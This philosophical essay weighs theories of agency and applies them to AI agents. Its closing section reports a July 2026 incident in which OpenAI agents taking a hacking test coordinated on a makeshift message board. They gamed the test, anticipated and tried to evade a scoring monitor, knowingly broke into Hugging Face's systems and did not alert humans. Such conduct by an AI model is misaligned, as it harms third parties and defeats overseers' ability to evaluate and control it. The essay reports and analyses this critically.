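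Bohr therefore refused to divide the particle from the equipment. A physicist observes a *phenomenon*, which includes both. Barad goes further and treats phenomena as the basic units of reality. Within each phenomenon, the arrangement determines what is measured and what does the measuring. Barad calls this division an *agential cut*. Bohr gives the example of a man finding his way around a dark room with a stick. If he grips it firmly, he feels the furniture at its tip, and the stick is part of him. If he holds it loosely, he feels the stick, which becomes another object in the room.

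Barad's term *apparatus* covers more than the equipment on the bench. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through a magnetic field in Frankfurt to see whether it would split. Stern later recalled that the glass plate looked blank until he held it close and breathed on it, and black traces slowly appeared. He could afford only cheap cigars, and the sulphur on his breath had turned the silver black. Barad counts the cigar as part of the apparatus, along with the social facts that led a man in Stern's position to smoke cheap cigars.

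On this view, neither Stern nor the silver possesses agency. In a sentence that Ruvalcaba de la Garza quotes from the 2003 article, Barad says that agency "is not an attribute whatsoever" but a doing. It consists in drawing and redrawing boundaries, which happens in physics laboratories, hospitals and offices. A different plate would have produced a different phenomenon, so what happens is open within limits. Barad calls intra-actions "constraining but not determining".

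The blog post *Reading Karen Barad's Interview in New Materialism* warns against taking Barad to mean agents or actors in Latour's sense. When Latour's angry man picks up a gun, both of them change, but the man and the gun existed separately beforehand. Barad would not start with two separate items. Latour is closer to Barad than this example suggests, because he also defines an actant by its answers to trials, so there is little to an actant apart from them. Bennett is further from Barad than Latour is, because she attributes a vitality of its own to every object, whereas Barad thinks the individual object is itself a result.

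Physics does not require anyone to accept Barad's view. David Bohm's 1952 theory, in which particles always have definite positions, gives the same predictions as the standard theory for these experiments, so a physicist can accept every measurement Bohr discussed and reject his account of what the measurements mean. Barad's view is also hard to extend from silver atoms to offices. Two clerks have names, debts and memories before they meet, and although working together will change them, it doesn't bring them into being. Still, where one thing ends and another begins in everyday life often depends on an arrangement that somebody has made.

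This idea is useful for thinking about AI agents. Testers who give several models the same tools will attribute differences in the results to the models, while testers who give one model several sets of tools will attribute them to the tools. Like the man with the stick, the testers decide through their set-up whether the web browser belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. But the model's weights were in a file before the test began, so the testers draw the agent's boundary without creating everything inside it.

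### New materialism applied to AI

N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, keeps the breadth of new materialism but distinguishes cognitive things from the rest. In *Unthought* (2017) she criticised new materialists for saying too little about cognition, which she defines as a process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning. *Bacteria to AI* (2025) places living things and AI systems in a single framework of cognition. In this framework, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is cognitive, and so is a language model, but a landslide is not, however much damage it does.

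Barandiaran and his colleagues would count Hayles's bacterium as an agent but not her language model, since the model does not keep itself in existence. Her framework suits people who think that an AI agent has something in common with animals that a speed bump lacks. Whether it fits AI agents depends largely on what counts as "meaning". When an AI agent reads an error message and tries another command, it uses the message as information about the task. A sceptic will say that the message means something only to the programmer who wrote it, and Hayles's definition alone does not settle the disagreement.

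In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Anna Puzio (2025) draws on actor-network theory and new materialism to describe the material side of language models, which people often think of as immaterial. She is less interested in what the models can do than in the conditions under which companies produce them, the way they take shape in our devices, and their effects on us and our bodies. She wants to show a hidden network that includes workers, technology companies and the environment.

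Crawford and Foster describe much of the same network, but Foster puts the companies in charge of it because they own the product. Puzio writes of many agents with different kinds of agency, and objects to the usual practice of looking for agency among the properties of an individual. Her approach usefully corrects the idea that a chatbot has no physical existence. But we could list every chip, cable and person behind an AI agent without learning whether it does one thing in order to achieve another. Puzio might answer that this is the individualistic question she wants to leave behind, but people who have to predict the agent's next step still need to ask it.

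In *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Francesco Striano, a philosopher at the University of Turin, tries to repair new materialism. He likes the way it separates agency from intelligence and consciousness, but he objects that if agency belongs only to whole systems, nobody can say what one part does to another. An assembly line, for example, sets the worker's pace and even shapes his posture, and a computer game trains its player in a similar way. Striano warns that if theorists drop such causes for fear of saying that technology determines history, they may end up in "techno-fatalism", in which the effects of technology just happen and no one can control them. He therefore keeps Barad's intra-action for the whole system and restores ordinary interaction between its parts.

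To describe the parts, Striano draws on *cybernetics*, the study of control and self-regulation in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is *feedback*, in which the result of a system's action returns to the system and alters what it does next, as in a thermostat, one of Wiener's examples. Striano distinguishes automatic machines, which follow a fixed programme, from *reflexive* ones, which can revise their own behaviour in light of past results. His example of a highly reflexive machine is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

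He defines an action as purposeful behaviour that solves "compatibility problems" and brings about metastable equilibria by transmitting information. A metastable equilibrium is a balance that holds for the time being but contains tensions that could upset it. He has in mind something like a crowded road where drivers and cars keep adjusting to one another. Such an action requires neither consciousness nor intention, so an AI system can perform one.

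Unlike Bennett, Striano can explain what an AI agent has that a brush fire lacks. He can also distinguish it from a thermostat, because an AI agent switches methods when one fails, while a thermostat corrects the temperature without ever changing its own rule. But because Striano wants to grant agency to artificial entities in general, this difference is one of degree in his theory. He describes the inner purpose of an AI system as algorithmic thinking, meaning that the system breaks a problem into steps and adjusts its strategy as it goes. That explains how a system pursues a goal, but not where the goal comes from. AlphaZero revised its play millions of times, but it never revised the aim of winning that its developers had given it.

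Striano takes the unusual position that designers cannot be accountable for outcomes they could neither control nor foresee, but that their responsibility grows as their machines become harder to predict. He thinks they must plan for failure and keep ways open for people to intervene.

### Agency so wide that it explains nothing

Critics need not share Marx's economics to object that if everything has agency, saying that a particular thing has it explains nothing. Gordana Jovanović, a theorist of psychology, argues largely from Marx, but her version of this objection doesn't depend on him. In *New Materialism, Technophilia and Emancipation* (2021), she accepts that matter affects people but denies that this makes causing something substantially the same as intending it. She adds that a theory which puts stones, animals and people on one level cannot explain how living things developed out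 of non-living ones, or human culture out of animal life.

Bennett grants part of this. She says that different materials have different powers, and that humans can experience themselves as forming intentions and can reflect on what they have done. But she doubts that people developed this ability on their own. She cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thinks that conscious reflection began with stone tools. On his account, the shape of an old scraper reminded the person who picked it up of a need she had had before and might have again, and so she began to think about past and future. If Stiegler is right, even the architect's power to plan has a history in which stones played a part. That history is speculative, and it concerns how people acquired intentions, so it gives no reason to think that the stones had any.

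Coole, whose work Bennett discusses, proposes a spectrum of "agentic capacities" that runs from bodily processes below awareness, through individuals, to social structures. This avoids treating agency as all or nothing, but it covers only human powers, because Coole regards politics as a human affair. Bennett wants to extend the spectrum to things. To prevent future blackouts, she writes, Congress will have to stand up to the energy industry, and reactive power "will also have to do its part", provided that nobody asks it to travel too far. She is joking, but a law that ignored how reactive power behaves would fail. Still, citizens can lobby Congress and vote its members out, while the only way to get reactive power to do its part is to build a plant closer to the customers. The extended spectrum therefore still needs to distinguish the members of the assemblage that people can argue with.

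New materialists can defend their theory better if they present it as advice on what to study. Political theorists seldom write about voltage, and Bennett's chapter shows why they should, because the deregulation of 1992 would have had different consequences if reactive power travelled well over long distances. Engineers already knew this, so her contribution was to bring it into political theory. Even Ivakhiv (2010), a friendly reader who saw much to gain from a fuller analysis of the blackout, thought in *vibrant food & energy matters* that the chapter illustrated her thesis without necessarily advancing it.

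### Drawing norms from matter

New materialists also hope that their theory will make people behave better, especially towards the environment. Jovanović objects that a theory which ranks nothing above anything else gives people no reason to do so. Oil and the seabird it coats are both material and active, so preferring the bird requires a standard that comes from neither. She concludes that a project of emancipation has to find its norms outside new materialism, and that only people can make the changes that climate change requires.

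Bennett's stated motive is a self-interested concern for "human survival and happiness", which is an ordinary human value, and she never claims to derive norms from matter. She expects the idea of vibrant matter to supply motivation. People often go on wasting even when they accept that they ought to waste less, and she thinks that moral principles have no effect without the right moods and habits. Her hunch is that the image of dead matter encourages people to conquer and consume, and that they would treat the world with more care if they saw it as alive. This answers the logical objection, but her argument now depends on a psychological claim that she does not test, and someone who comes to see a river as a lively power might want a higher dam instead of respecting it.

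Jovanović also argues that the turn to matter is itself a change in how people talk. She writes that matter no more started vibrating at the millennium than the earth started revolving in 1543, when Copernicus published his book. New materialists can welcome the comparison, because the earth had been moving all along. A theory that humans thought of can still be true, and it can be about more than humans. Jovanović is more convincing when she says that a new picture of matter changes little by itself. New Jersey's garbage hills will keep leaking into the groundwater until somebody pays to line them, and a council can do that because the seepage poisons wells, without having heard of thing-power.

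## Marxist objections to both theories, and the replies

Jovanović's complaint that new materialists give agency to everything doesn't depend on Marx, but other critics argue directly from him. They usually criticise Latour and Bennett together, because Bennett took much of her vocabulary from Latour. They think that talk of active things hides who has power over whom. Latour and Bennett had replies to much of this, some written before the objections.

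### Consequences without agency

Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist at Lund University, states his objection in the title of *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017). He doesn't dispute that machines change what happens, but he thinks "agency" is the wrong word for it. He explains his reasons at length in *Los objetos no tienen deseos* (2021), the Spanish version of his article "Objects Don't Have Desires".

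Hornborg takes up a remark by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson about the difference between kicking a stone and kicking a dog. Bateson's point was that the stone moves with the energy of the kick, whereas the dog has energy of its own. Hornborg is more interested in the dog's ability to bite, cower or run away. For him, agency is this capacity to choose a response.

Hornborg draws on the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn to explain why dogs have this capacity and stones don't. Kohn holds that living things, unlike non-living ones, use signs to represent the world in some way. A dog, for example, can take a raised foot as a sign that it is about to be kicked. Kohn calls such beings *selves* and holds that only they have agency. A snowflake or a whirlpool organises itself but is not a self, because it doesn't interpret anything around it as a sign.

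Humans also use *symbols*, signs such as words and banknotes that stand for something purely by convention. Hornborg thinks no other creature does. On his view, nothing means anything to an artefact because it isn't alive, and any meaning it has for us comes from the people who design, use and interpret it. He concludes that artefacts have effects but do not act.

This conclusion does not require the claim about symbols. If using signs is enough for agency, a dog has agency, and Hornborg agrees. He treats intention as a special case of purpose that also requires self-awareness. He therefore attributes more to animals than Marx does, who holds that a bee builds but does not labour. "Agency" in Hornborg's sense lies somewhere between goal-directed behaviour, which a thermostat also shows, and intentional action.

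The step from "not alive" to "can't respond to signs" is doubtful. It causes no problem for a door-closer, since nobody thinks a door-closer interprets the push it receives. But an AI agent at least appears to respond to error messages, which are made of symbols. Hornborg says that an artefact can only be a vehicle for communication between beings equipped for it, so he might compare the AI agent to a telephone, but a telephone doesn't compose what it transmits. Whether an AI agent interprets anything depends on how it works, and its lack of a metabolism doesn't settle the question.

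Hornborg also shifts among life, sentience and the use of signs as his criterion for agency. A dog meets all three and a door-closer meets none, so the choice doesn't matter in those cases. But a bacterium is alive and probably feels nothing, and a language model handles signs without being alive. His argument succeeds for the hinges and hotel keys that Latour wrote about, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems have agency.

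Hornborg has another argument, similar to Jovanović's, that doesn't depend on what life is. He quotes a 2017 passage in which Latour treats existing and having meaning as the same, and ascribes both to every agent. If to exist is already to act, Hornborg replies, we could drop the word "agency" without loss. This is a fair objection to that passage and to Bennett. Latour's earlier test is less vulnerable to it, because a hotel key in a locked drawer fails the test today and may pass tomorrow. Under that test, calling something an agent gives us some information about the occasion, but little about what kind of thing it is.

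Hornborg is hardest on Latour's 1996 book about Aramis, an automated transport system designed for Paris that never entered service. Latour gives the project needs and desires, above all the desire to be born. Hornborg says Latour tried to escape anthropocentrism and ended up with anthropomorphism. If Latour meant the desires literally, Hornborg is right, since the only desires anyone has found in the story belonged to people who wanted the system or opposed it. If Latour meant them as a way of telling the story, the objection no longer applies, but readers then have no reason to believe that machines have aims.

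### The same thing under different owners

The political theorist Simon Choat is a milder critic. In *Science, Agency, and Ontology* (2018), he says that new materialists, among whom he counts Latour, should argue with Marx instead of dismissing him. By his account, they object that Marxists treat matter as passive and think any agency things have comes from people. They also object that Marxists use "capitalism" as a cause when it is only the result of countless particular dealings. Latour wrote in 1988 that capitalism does not exist.

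Choat replies that Marxists have not regarded matter as passive. Marx and Engels wrote that people produce within material limits that don't depend on their will. Later Marxists declined to build their theory on a concept of matter because physicists keep revising that concept, as they did between Newton and Einstein. The Italian philosopher Lucio Colletti added that every object is material, so calling one material "is still to say nothing" about it. Choat concedes that Marx sometimes celebrates human mastery over nature, an attitude new materialists attack.

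Marxists ask instead how people produce a thing, who owns it and what they use it for. Marx called a thing's place in these relations its *social form*. A loaf that a woman bakes for her own supper is useful, but it becomes a commodity if she offers it for sale. Her kitchen oven becomes fixed capital if she moves it into a bakery and hires someone to run it.

Choat applies this to Bennett's remark that a woodworker is best placed to recognise the liveliness of wood. He asks which woodworker she means. A medieval craftsman, a modern factory hand and a capitalist with a weekend hobby may all plane wood, but the factory hand doesn't own the wood or choose the pace of work, and has little time to notice the grain.

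These differences have a history, and Choat thinks new materialists can't explain it. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx says that we need to explain people's separation from the natural conditions of their work, not their unity with them. Choat says that workers before capitalism owned the land and materials they worked with, alone or in common, whereas under capitalism they can use land and tools only by working for whoever owns them. This simplifies a past that included slavery and serfdom, but it lets Choat ask what made the idea of passive matter so useful. Coole and Frost trace the idea to Descartes but leave that question open. Choat answers that people who own land and direct others' work on it can regard nature as an external stock of resources.

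The charge that new materialists ignore history applies better to Bennett than to Latour. Bennett mentions the deregulation of 1992, but her theory gives her no reason to, and she could describe a medieval watermill as an assemblage in the same terms as the power grid. Latour has an account of the modern period, in which people produce more and more mixtures of nature and society while insisting that the two are separate, but he doesn't explain why many places change in the same way at once. Marx's account of why owners adopt machines implies that cheap labour should delay machinery even in trades he had never visited. A follower of Latour who studied English stone-breaking could discover that low wages had kept out the stone-breaking machine, but Latour's theory would give her no reason to expect the same on the canals.

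Choat also accuses new materialists of "crude materialism", Marx's term for treating the powers a thing gets from its place in society as natural. Latour can answer this with an example from his lecture *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, in which a pad of cotton absorbs water on a laboratory bench before anyone knows its properties. People call it "hydrophilic" only afterwards, as if absorbing water were just one of its attributes. Latour also thinks we learn what a thing can do by putting it in a situation, and that we go wrong if we forget the situation. But the charge does apply to Bennett, because she locates vitality in the thing itself.

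Choat goes too far when he says that "the properties of an object vary as their social form varies". His example is an electricity line, which he says is different when it acts as fixed capital. A line's electrical resistance is the same whoever owns it, though ownership may affect whether anyone cuts back the trees beneath it. Choat says that the most significant factor in the 2003 blackout was a private owner that put profit before maintenance. He may be right, but to show it he would have to compare private grids with public ones, and he doesn't. That comparison would be what Latour calls a trial, so Latour's method could help to check the Marxist claim.

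### Ranking the causes

Bennett admits that her account of the blackout echoes FirstEnergy, which said that "no one really is to blame". Choat finds this damning, and cites Coca-Cola, whose website said that the causes of obesity are too varied to hold any one agent accountable. He wants a "hierarchy of causation" rather than a scapegoat. It would show which actants mattered more than others and what structures they acted within, because people who want to change a situation must know where to intervene.

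Bennett had partly answered this in 2015, in a reply to other critics. She said she should have made it clearer that her alternative to blame includes working out which parts of an assemblage are its "key operators" at a given time. Choat doubts that her framework can identify them. It allows the attempt but offers no help with it. The engineers who investigated the blackout could rank its causes because they knew how much current a sagging line would carry.

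Hornborg compares Bennett's view to the medieval trials in which people prosecuted insects for ruining crops. The comparison is unfair, because Bennett wants less blame overall and does not propose prosecuting nonhuman things such as the power grid.

### Somebody to oppose

Andreas Malm, a historian of steam power, made the most political of these objections in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018). He holds that society and nature consist of the same stuff but have different properties. Coal gives off carbon dioxide whoever burns it, whereas a company burns coal because doing so is profitable, and other people can make it stop. Malm argues that theorists who treat global warming as a single tangle of carbon, engines and shareholders lose sight of the shareholders, the only part anyone can oppose.

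Hornborg draws the line between society and nature in a similar place, using his claim about symbols. He thinks most things have aspects of both, so society and nature aren't separate regions of the world. But prices and laws exist only as long as people share certain conventions, while the carbon cycle would continue without any. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to study capitalism and the carbon cycle with the same concepts. He also asks whom the American theorist Donna Haraway is addressing when she says that we are all responsible for the conditions in which many species can flourish. She has spent years dissolving the boundary between humans and other beings, which leaves it unclear who "we" are.

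Latour's *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004) shows that his vocabulary doesn't stop anyone from having opponents. It quotes a memo by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who thought the scientific debate about global warming was closing against his party and advised Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" a primary issue. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty goes into making a scientific fact, and he wondered whether he had helped people like Luntz. He could still distinguish a lobbyist from a molecule, and someone who calls both of them actants can still direct her political demands at the lobbyist.

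Malm's objection is therefore too strong if it means that Latour's theory logically rules out having an enemy. The weaker objection that Latour knew whom to oppose from reading the newspapers, with no help from his theory, holds up better. Verso's *Bruno Latour Occupy Earth* makes the related complaint that his later lectures on the climate mention the fossil fuel business only in passing.

The line between society and nature doesn't identify an opponent either. A pensioner who heats her flat and the owner of the power station that supplies it are both on the social side. For this reason Choat, following the environmental historian Jason Moore, warns against treating humanity as a single agent. Malm can distinguish the pensioner from the owner because he also has a theory of property, and he could still use most of that theory if he and Latour agreed to drop the word "nature".

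### Whether "fetish" is an insult

The two sides disagree most sharply about fetishism, Marx's term for mistaking relations between people for powers of things. Hornborg notes in his 2017 article that posthumanists find the concept condescending, while Marxists find it emancipatory.

Hornborg (2001), in *Symbolic technologies*, extends Marx's account of fetishism from commodities to machines. He argues that when we credit technology with a productivity of its own, we hide an unequal exchange of labour time and land. British industry in the age of steam depended on the Atlantic slave trade and on American plantations, which supplied cotton grown with other people's labour on other people's land, even though its output seemed to come from ingenious engines. On this view, a machine saves time and space for those who can afford it by using the time and space of those who can't.

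Latour replies to the whole tradition of such arguments. He describes a routine in which a critic always beats a believer. Suppose a woman says that a saint's statue cured her. The critic tells her the statue does nothing and she is projecting her wishes on to it. Latour calls this putting the object in the *fairy position*. If she then takes pride in her power to project, the critic explains that forces she can't see, such as her class or her genes, determine what she does. These forces are in the *fact position*, and nobody asks how they came to count as facts. The critic wins both times because he never puts the same thing in both positions.

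Latour adds that critics do not apply their critique to the things they love. He says neither treatment could account for the God he prayed to, the works of art he cherished or the colon cancer he had been fighting. He describes calling something a fetish as "the ultimate gratuitous, disrespectful, insane, and barbarous gesture".

Marx combines the two treatments of objects that Latour says critics keep apart. He thinks value only seems to be a property of the hand-loom weaver's cloth, yet can ruin her whatever she believes. He also examines the cause, since much of *Capital* is about how wages, hours and machines produce it. Latour's description fits critics who mention capitalism without explaining it. It also fits a remark by the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, which Hornborg cites as the classical view in anthropology, that things have no being or movement in human society except through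 the significance people give them. Lead in drinking water is a counterexample to that remark, since it poisons children whose parents have never heard of it.

In *Knot-work not networks, or anti-anti-antifetishism and the ANTipolitics machine*, an article in the anthropological journal HAU, Keir Martin turns the charge of condescension against Latour. The title refers to Marx's opposition to fetishism, Latour's opposition to antifetishism, and Martin's opposition to Latour. Martin argues that for some people, insisting on what is special about human beings matters greatly in politics. For example, a warehouse worker may complain that her managers treat her like a machine. A theorist who tells her that the line between people and machines is a modern prejudice may be showing the elitist disdain that he claims to have given up. Martin is right that respect for people's own descriptions can't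 count only in favour of Latour, because some of those people draw the line that Latour wants to erase.

Hornborg objects to the method of some ethnographers, who now refuse to separate what their informants perceive from what is the case because they think doing so looks down on the informants. He points out that nobody in a particular place, whether an American shopper or an Amazonian villager, can see the whole of a global system of exchange. A researcher who reports only what a shopper sees will therefore record the price of a shirt but miss the system of exchange behind it.

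Latour answers in the same essay that the critic should be "the one who assembles", who finds out how many participants had to come together for a thing to exist. His example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003. Most people had taken the shuttle for granted, but after thousands of searchers collected the debris and laid it out in a hall as evidence, people could see how much was needed to make it fly. Someone who did the same for the five-pound shirt would find the wages of the people who sewed it. Hornborg wants to find those wages too, so the dispute here is about how far researchers should trace what went into the shirt, and Latour's method doesn't require them to stop at the shop.

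Hornborg's boldest claim about fetishism is harder to defend. *The political economy of technofetishism* (HAU, 2015) compares modern machines with the artefacts of Amazonian peoples, who may attribute personhood and intentions to them. Outsiders tend to conclude that such an artefact has power only through people's minds. Hornborg says the same of machines, because modern technology depends on exchange rates and financial strategies, which rest on human perceptions. He calls technology "a globalized form of magic". Prices do affect whether a farmer can buy diesel for her tractor. But once the tank is full, the engine runs whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas a spell would do nothing if everyone stopped believing in it.

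### Does demystifying always lead back to people?

In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett argues that demystifiers assume any power a thing seems to have is a human power projected on to it. So they always uncover something human, such as a wish to dominate or to avoid responsibility, and never learn whether things had any agency, because they ruled it out at the start. She still thinks citizens need demystification to hold officials to account, but she wants people to ask other questions too, such as what would happen to energy policy if people thought of electricity as an actant as well as a resource or a commodity.

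She is right that a demystifier who assumes people are behind every effect will always find someone to blame, like a detective who treats every death as a murder, even when the victim drank from a well with natural arsenic in it. But starting from a suspicion is harmless if the investigation can show it to be wrong. Marx's idea of fetishism allows for this, because we can ask of any power, as he did of the loom's, whether it would survive a change of owner. The arsenic would poison people whoever owned the well, although it might matter who could afford a deeper one. An honest demystifier will therefore sometimes find that the thing itself was responsible for the effect.

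The same complaint applies to Bennett. Anyone who starts by assuming that all matter has a vitality of its own will find vitality in gloves and bottle caps, just as a bad Marxist who starts by assuming that the ruling class is behind everything will find it everywhere. Bennett at least says plainly that she is making an assumption and asks readers to try it.

### Attempts to join the two sides

Crowley's *Accidental Agents* describes a stand-off among philosophers and theorists. Some hold that only conscious beings with sovereign wills can take effective political action, while others see agency as distributed across groupings of people and things. Several writers close to Marxism have tried to move beyond this disagreement.

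The British geographer Noel Castree proposed a compromise in "False Antitheses?" (2002), combining a weak version of actor-network theory with a Marxism that focuses on relations instead of treating society and nature as fixed blocks. Under this compromise, Marxists accept that networks include things as well as people, and that nobody acts on nature from outside. Actor-network theorists accept that some processes, such as the pursuit of profit, run through many networks and make them alike, and that some members direct a network far more than others do. Latour would have found the actor-network theorists' concession hard to accept, because he thought shared patterns needed explaining and could never serve as explanations. But it gives Choat the ranking of causes he asks for, without requiring anyone to say that machines have desires.

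Two other geographers, Scott Kirsch and Don Mitchell, asked in "The Nature of Things" (2004) why some networks last. Latour's answer was that people attach their programmes to durable things, as the hotel manager did with his metal weights. Kirsch and Mitchell argue that networks last because of dead labour, the past work embodied in things. This helps explain why anyone keeps up the repairs, which Latour's description leaves out. An owner who has paid for a mill loses money every day it stands idle, so he has a reason to oil the machinery and find people to tend it. The explanation works best for things that people have made and can sell. It works less well for the winds that carried Portuguese ships home from Africa, which were as indispensable as the ships but did not depend on past labour.

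In a 2014 article, the basis for the Theory, Culture & Society video *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*, Hornborg complains that Marxists, like everyone else, attribute the power of machines to the machines' own properties. He blames a habit, which he traces to Descartes, of separating material objects from social exchange. At the time, he thought the only way to escape this habit was something like Latour's approach to artefacts, though he faulted Latour for neglecting exploitation. His complaint also challenges Marx's distinction between a machine and capital's use of it, because a British mill owned by its weavers would still have owed some of its advantage to cheap plantation cotton.

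By 2021 Hornborg rejected any agency of artefacts, but a footnote in that article brings him close to the people he criticises. He grants that talk of "object agency" contains a relevant observation, that the design of artefacts shapes relations between the people who use them. His example is general-purpose money, which can buy anything and so encourages people to exchange everything for everything else. Marx dismissed Robert Owen's followers, who wanted to replace money, because he thought the relations of production had to change first. Hornborg suggests the reverse, that money is the source of capitalist property relations. This credits an artefact with more power over history than Latour claimed for a door-closer. Hornborg calls that power causal to avoid calling it agency, so much of his dispute with Latour here is about terminology.

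In *Fetishism*, Hillani defines fetishising something as hiding the relations that make it what it is, a definition that both sides might accept. People do this when they think that a price belongs to the cloth, as Marx said, or that "hydrophilic" names a property that cotton has apart from any trial. Hillani applies the same idea to persons, arguing that the sharp division between persons and things and the central place of agency in modern politics also conceal relations. Hornborg could accept the definition more easily than its application to persons, because his case against Latour depends on the division between living agents and other things.

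In a 2015 reply in HAU, *Agency between humanism and posthumanism*, Andrew Kipnis answered Martin and another contributor, who had argued that Latour's idea of agency undermines criticism of capitalism. Kipnis rejects the choice between accepting and refusing Latour wholesale. He concludes that critical ethnographers are inhibited by habits in the way people apply actor-network theory, not by its theory of agency. Those habits come partly from actor-network theory's insistence on painstaking fieldwork. A 2015 post on the blog Circling Squares, *Andrew Kipnis on agency, ANT and the limits of ethnography*, agreed that agency as such was not the important issue.

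Kipnis's explanation fits the cases well. An ethnographer who spends a year in a factory can record every jammed conveyor and every argument with the foreman, but may have no time to study the bank that lent the money or the foreign rival whose prices set the pace of work. Latour's rules allow her to study both. A Marxist would tell her to start with the bank and the rival, at the risk of overlooking the conveyor.

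## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, described in three ways

Anyone explaining the attack on Hugging Face must choose where to begin, as the ethnographer in the factory must. The explanation could start with the investors waiting for OpenAI's next model, with the agents and whatever connected them, or with the set-up of the test the agents were taking. Marxists, actor-network theorists and new materialists would choose differently, but they would work from much the same facts, because most of what outsiders know comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one of them. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learnt in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood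 Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The test and the attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code, then submit the code as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet.

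ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible by the prescribed route, and OpenAI says that there are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. From 7 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work and let some of them run for days. Most of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never meant to release.

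On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could leave messages in a shared store from which the agents fetched software, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted rest on the running notes that models like these write as they work, and on what the agent did next.

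Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that another model would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its code the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents would have passed if they had handed in the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier runs of the test, which might show how the scoring worked.

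About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 11 July they got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main reason about 60 of them joined. These figures are rough, because an AI model did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

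Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. At least one called the activity malicious and did not join. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

The attack faded on 12 July, when a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems.

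### In what sense the attack was against OpenAI

The attack defeated OpenAI's purpose of measuring a skill. The agents also broke their instructions, which allowed only one route to each code, and got through the barriers around them. OpenAI calls their actions "unintended", and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

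But the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. A schoolgirl who breaks into an examiner's office to find the marking scheme defies her school, but she does it for a mark the school taught her to want. Marcus took some comfort from this in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written in July, saying that the system had formed no goal of its own and was only trying to cheat on a test.

In transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents noted that they had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems and went ahead. This weakens another early reading, Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

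OpenAI's training had also encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this sort of cheating had increased over the runs that produced the models in the attack. The agents therefore went against OpenAI's wishes and instructions while doing more of what its scoring had reinforced, so it is incomplete to say simply that they rebelled or that they obeyed.

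### A Marxist description

A Marxist would begin with OpenAI's need to sell something. A commentary on the attack, published on the American left-wing site Common Dreams, notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, from investors including Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft. They are betting that the first AI that can work on its own will be hugely profitable. The writer doubts that the agents have feelings or consciousness, and worries most about the collective of employees, investors, corporations and politicians who all gain if AI keeps improving. They needn't conspire, because "the incentives line up all by themselves". The writer adds that during the Cold War nobody seriously proposed letting competing companies run the nuclear arms race and regulate themselves.

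The commentary wrongly states that more than seven per cent of the transcripts showed successful cheating. Wijk and colleagues' seven per cent covers agents in small trials that falsified entries in their own records. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on this figure.

Other left-wing writers say less about the attack itself. The article in Links predicts that the companies' safety measures will remain a formality that absorbs public anxiety. Smith, in *In the crosshairs of AI*, interviews two technology workers about the industry's pursuit of profit. One recalls Microsoft promoting the idea that artificial general intelligence would have arrived once a model made $100 billion in profits.

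The parts of the Marxist account about competition and money come from left commentators. The rest comes from applying Marx's concepts to the two August reports. The agents were products of past work by the people who wrote their training text, the engineers who trained them and the researchers who devised the test. OpenAI ran the test to decide what safeguards a model would need before it went on sale, so the test was a stage in making a commodity. OpenAI says that models which can work persistently for long periods are crucial for complex tasks. A firm that sells automated work wants software that keeps going unattended, much as a mill owner wants looms that don't stop. The same persistence kept the agents looking for a way around tasks they could not do.

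OpenAI also acted in haste. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the shared store so heavily that it crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the message board behind the attack appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A Marxist would compare this with the mill owners whom competition forced to keep reinvesting, because a company that stops testing for a month falls a month behind its rivals.

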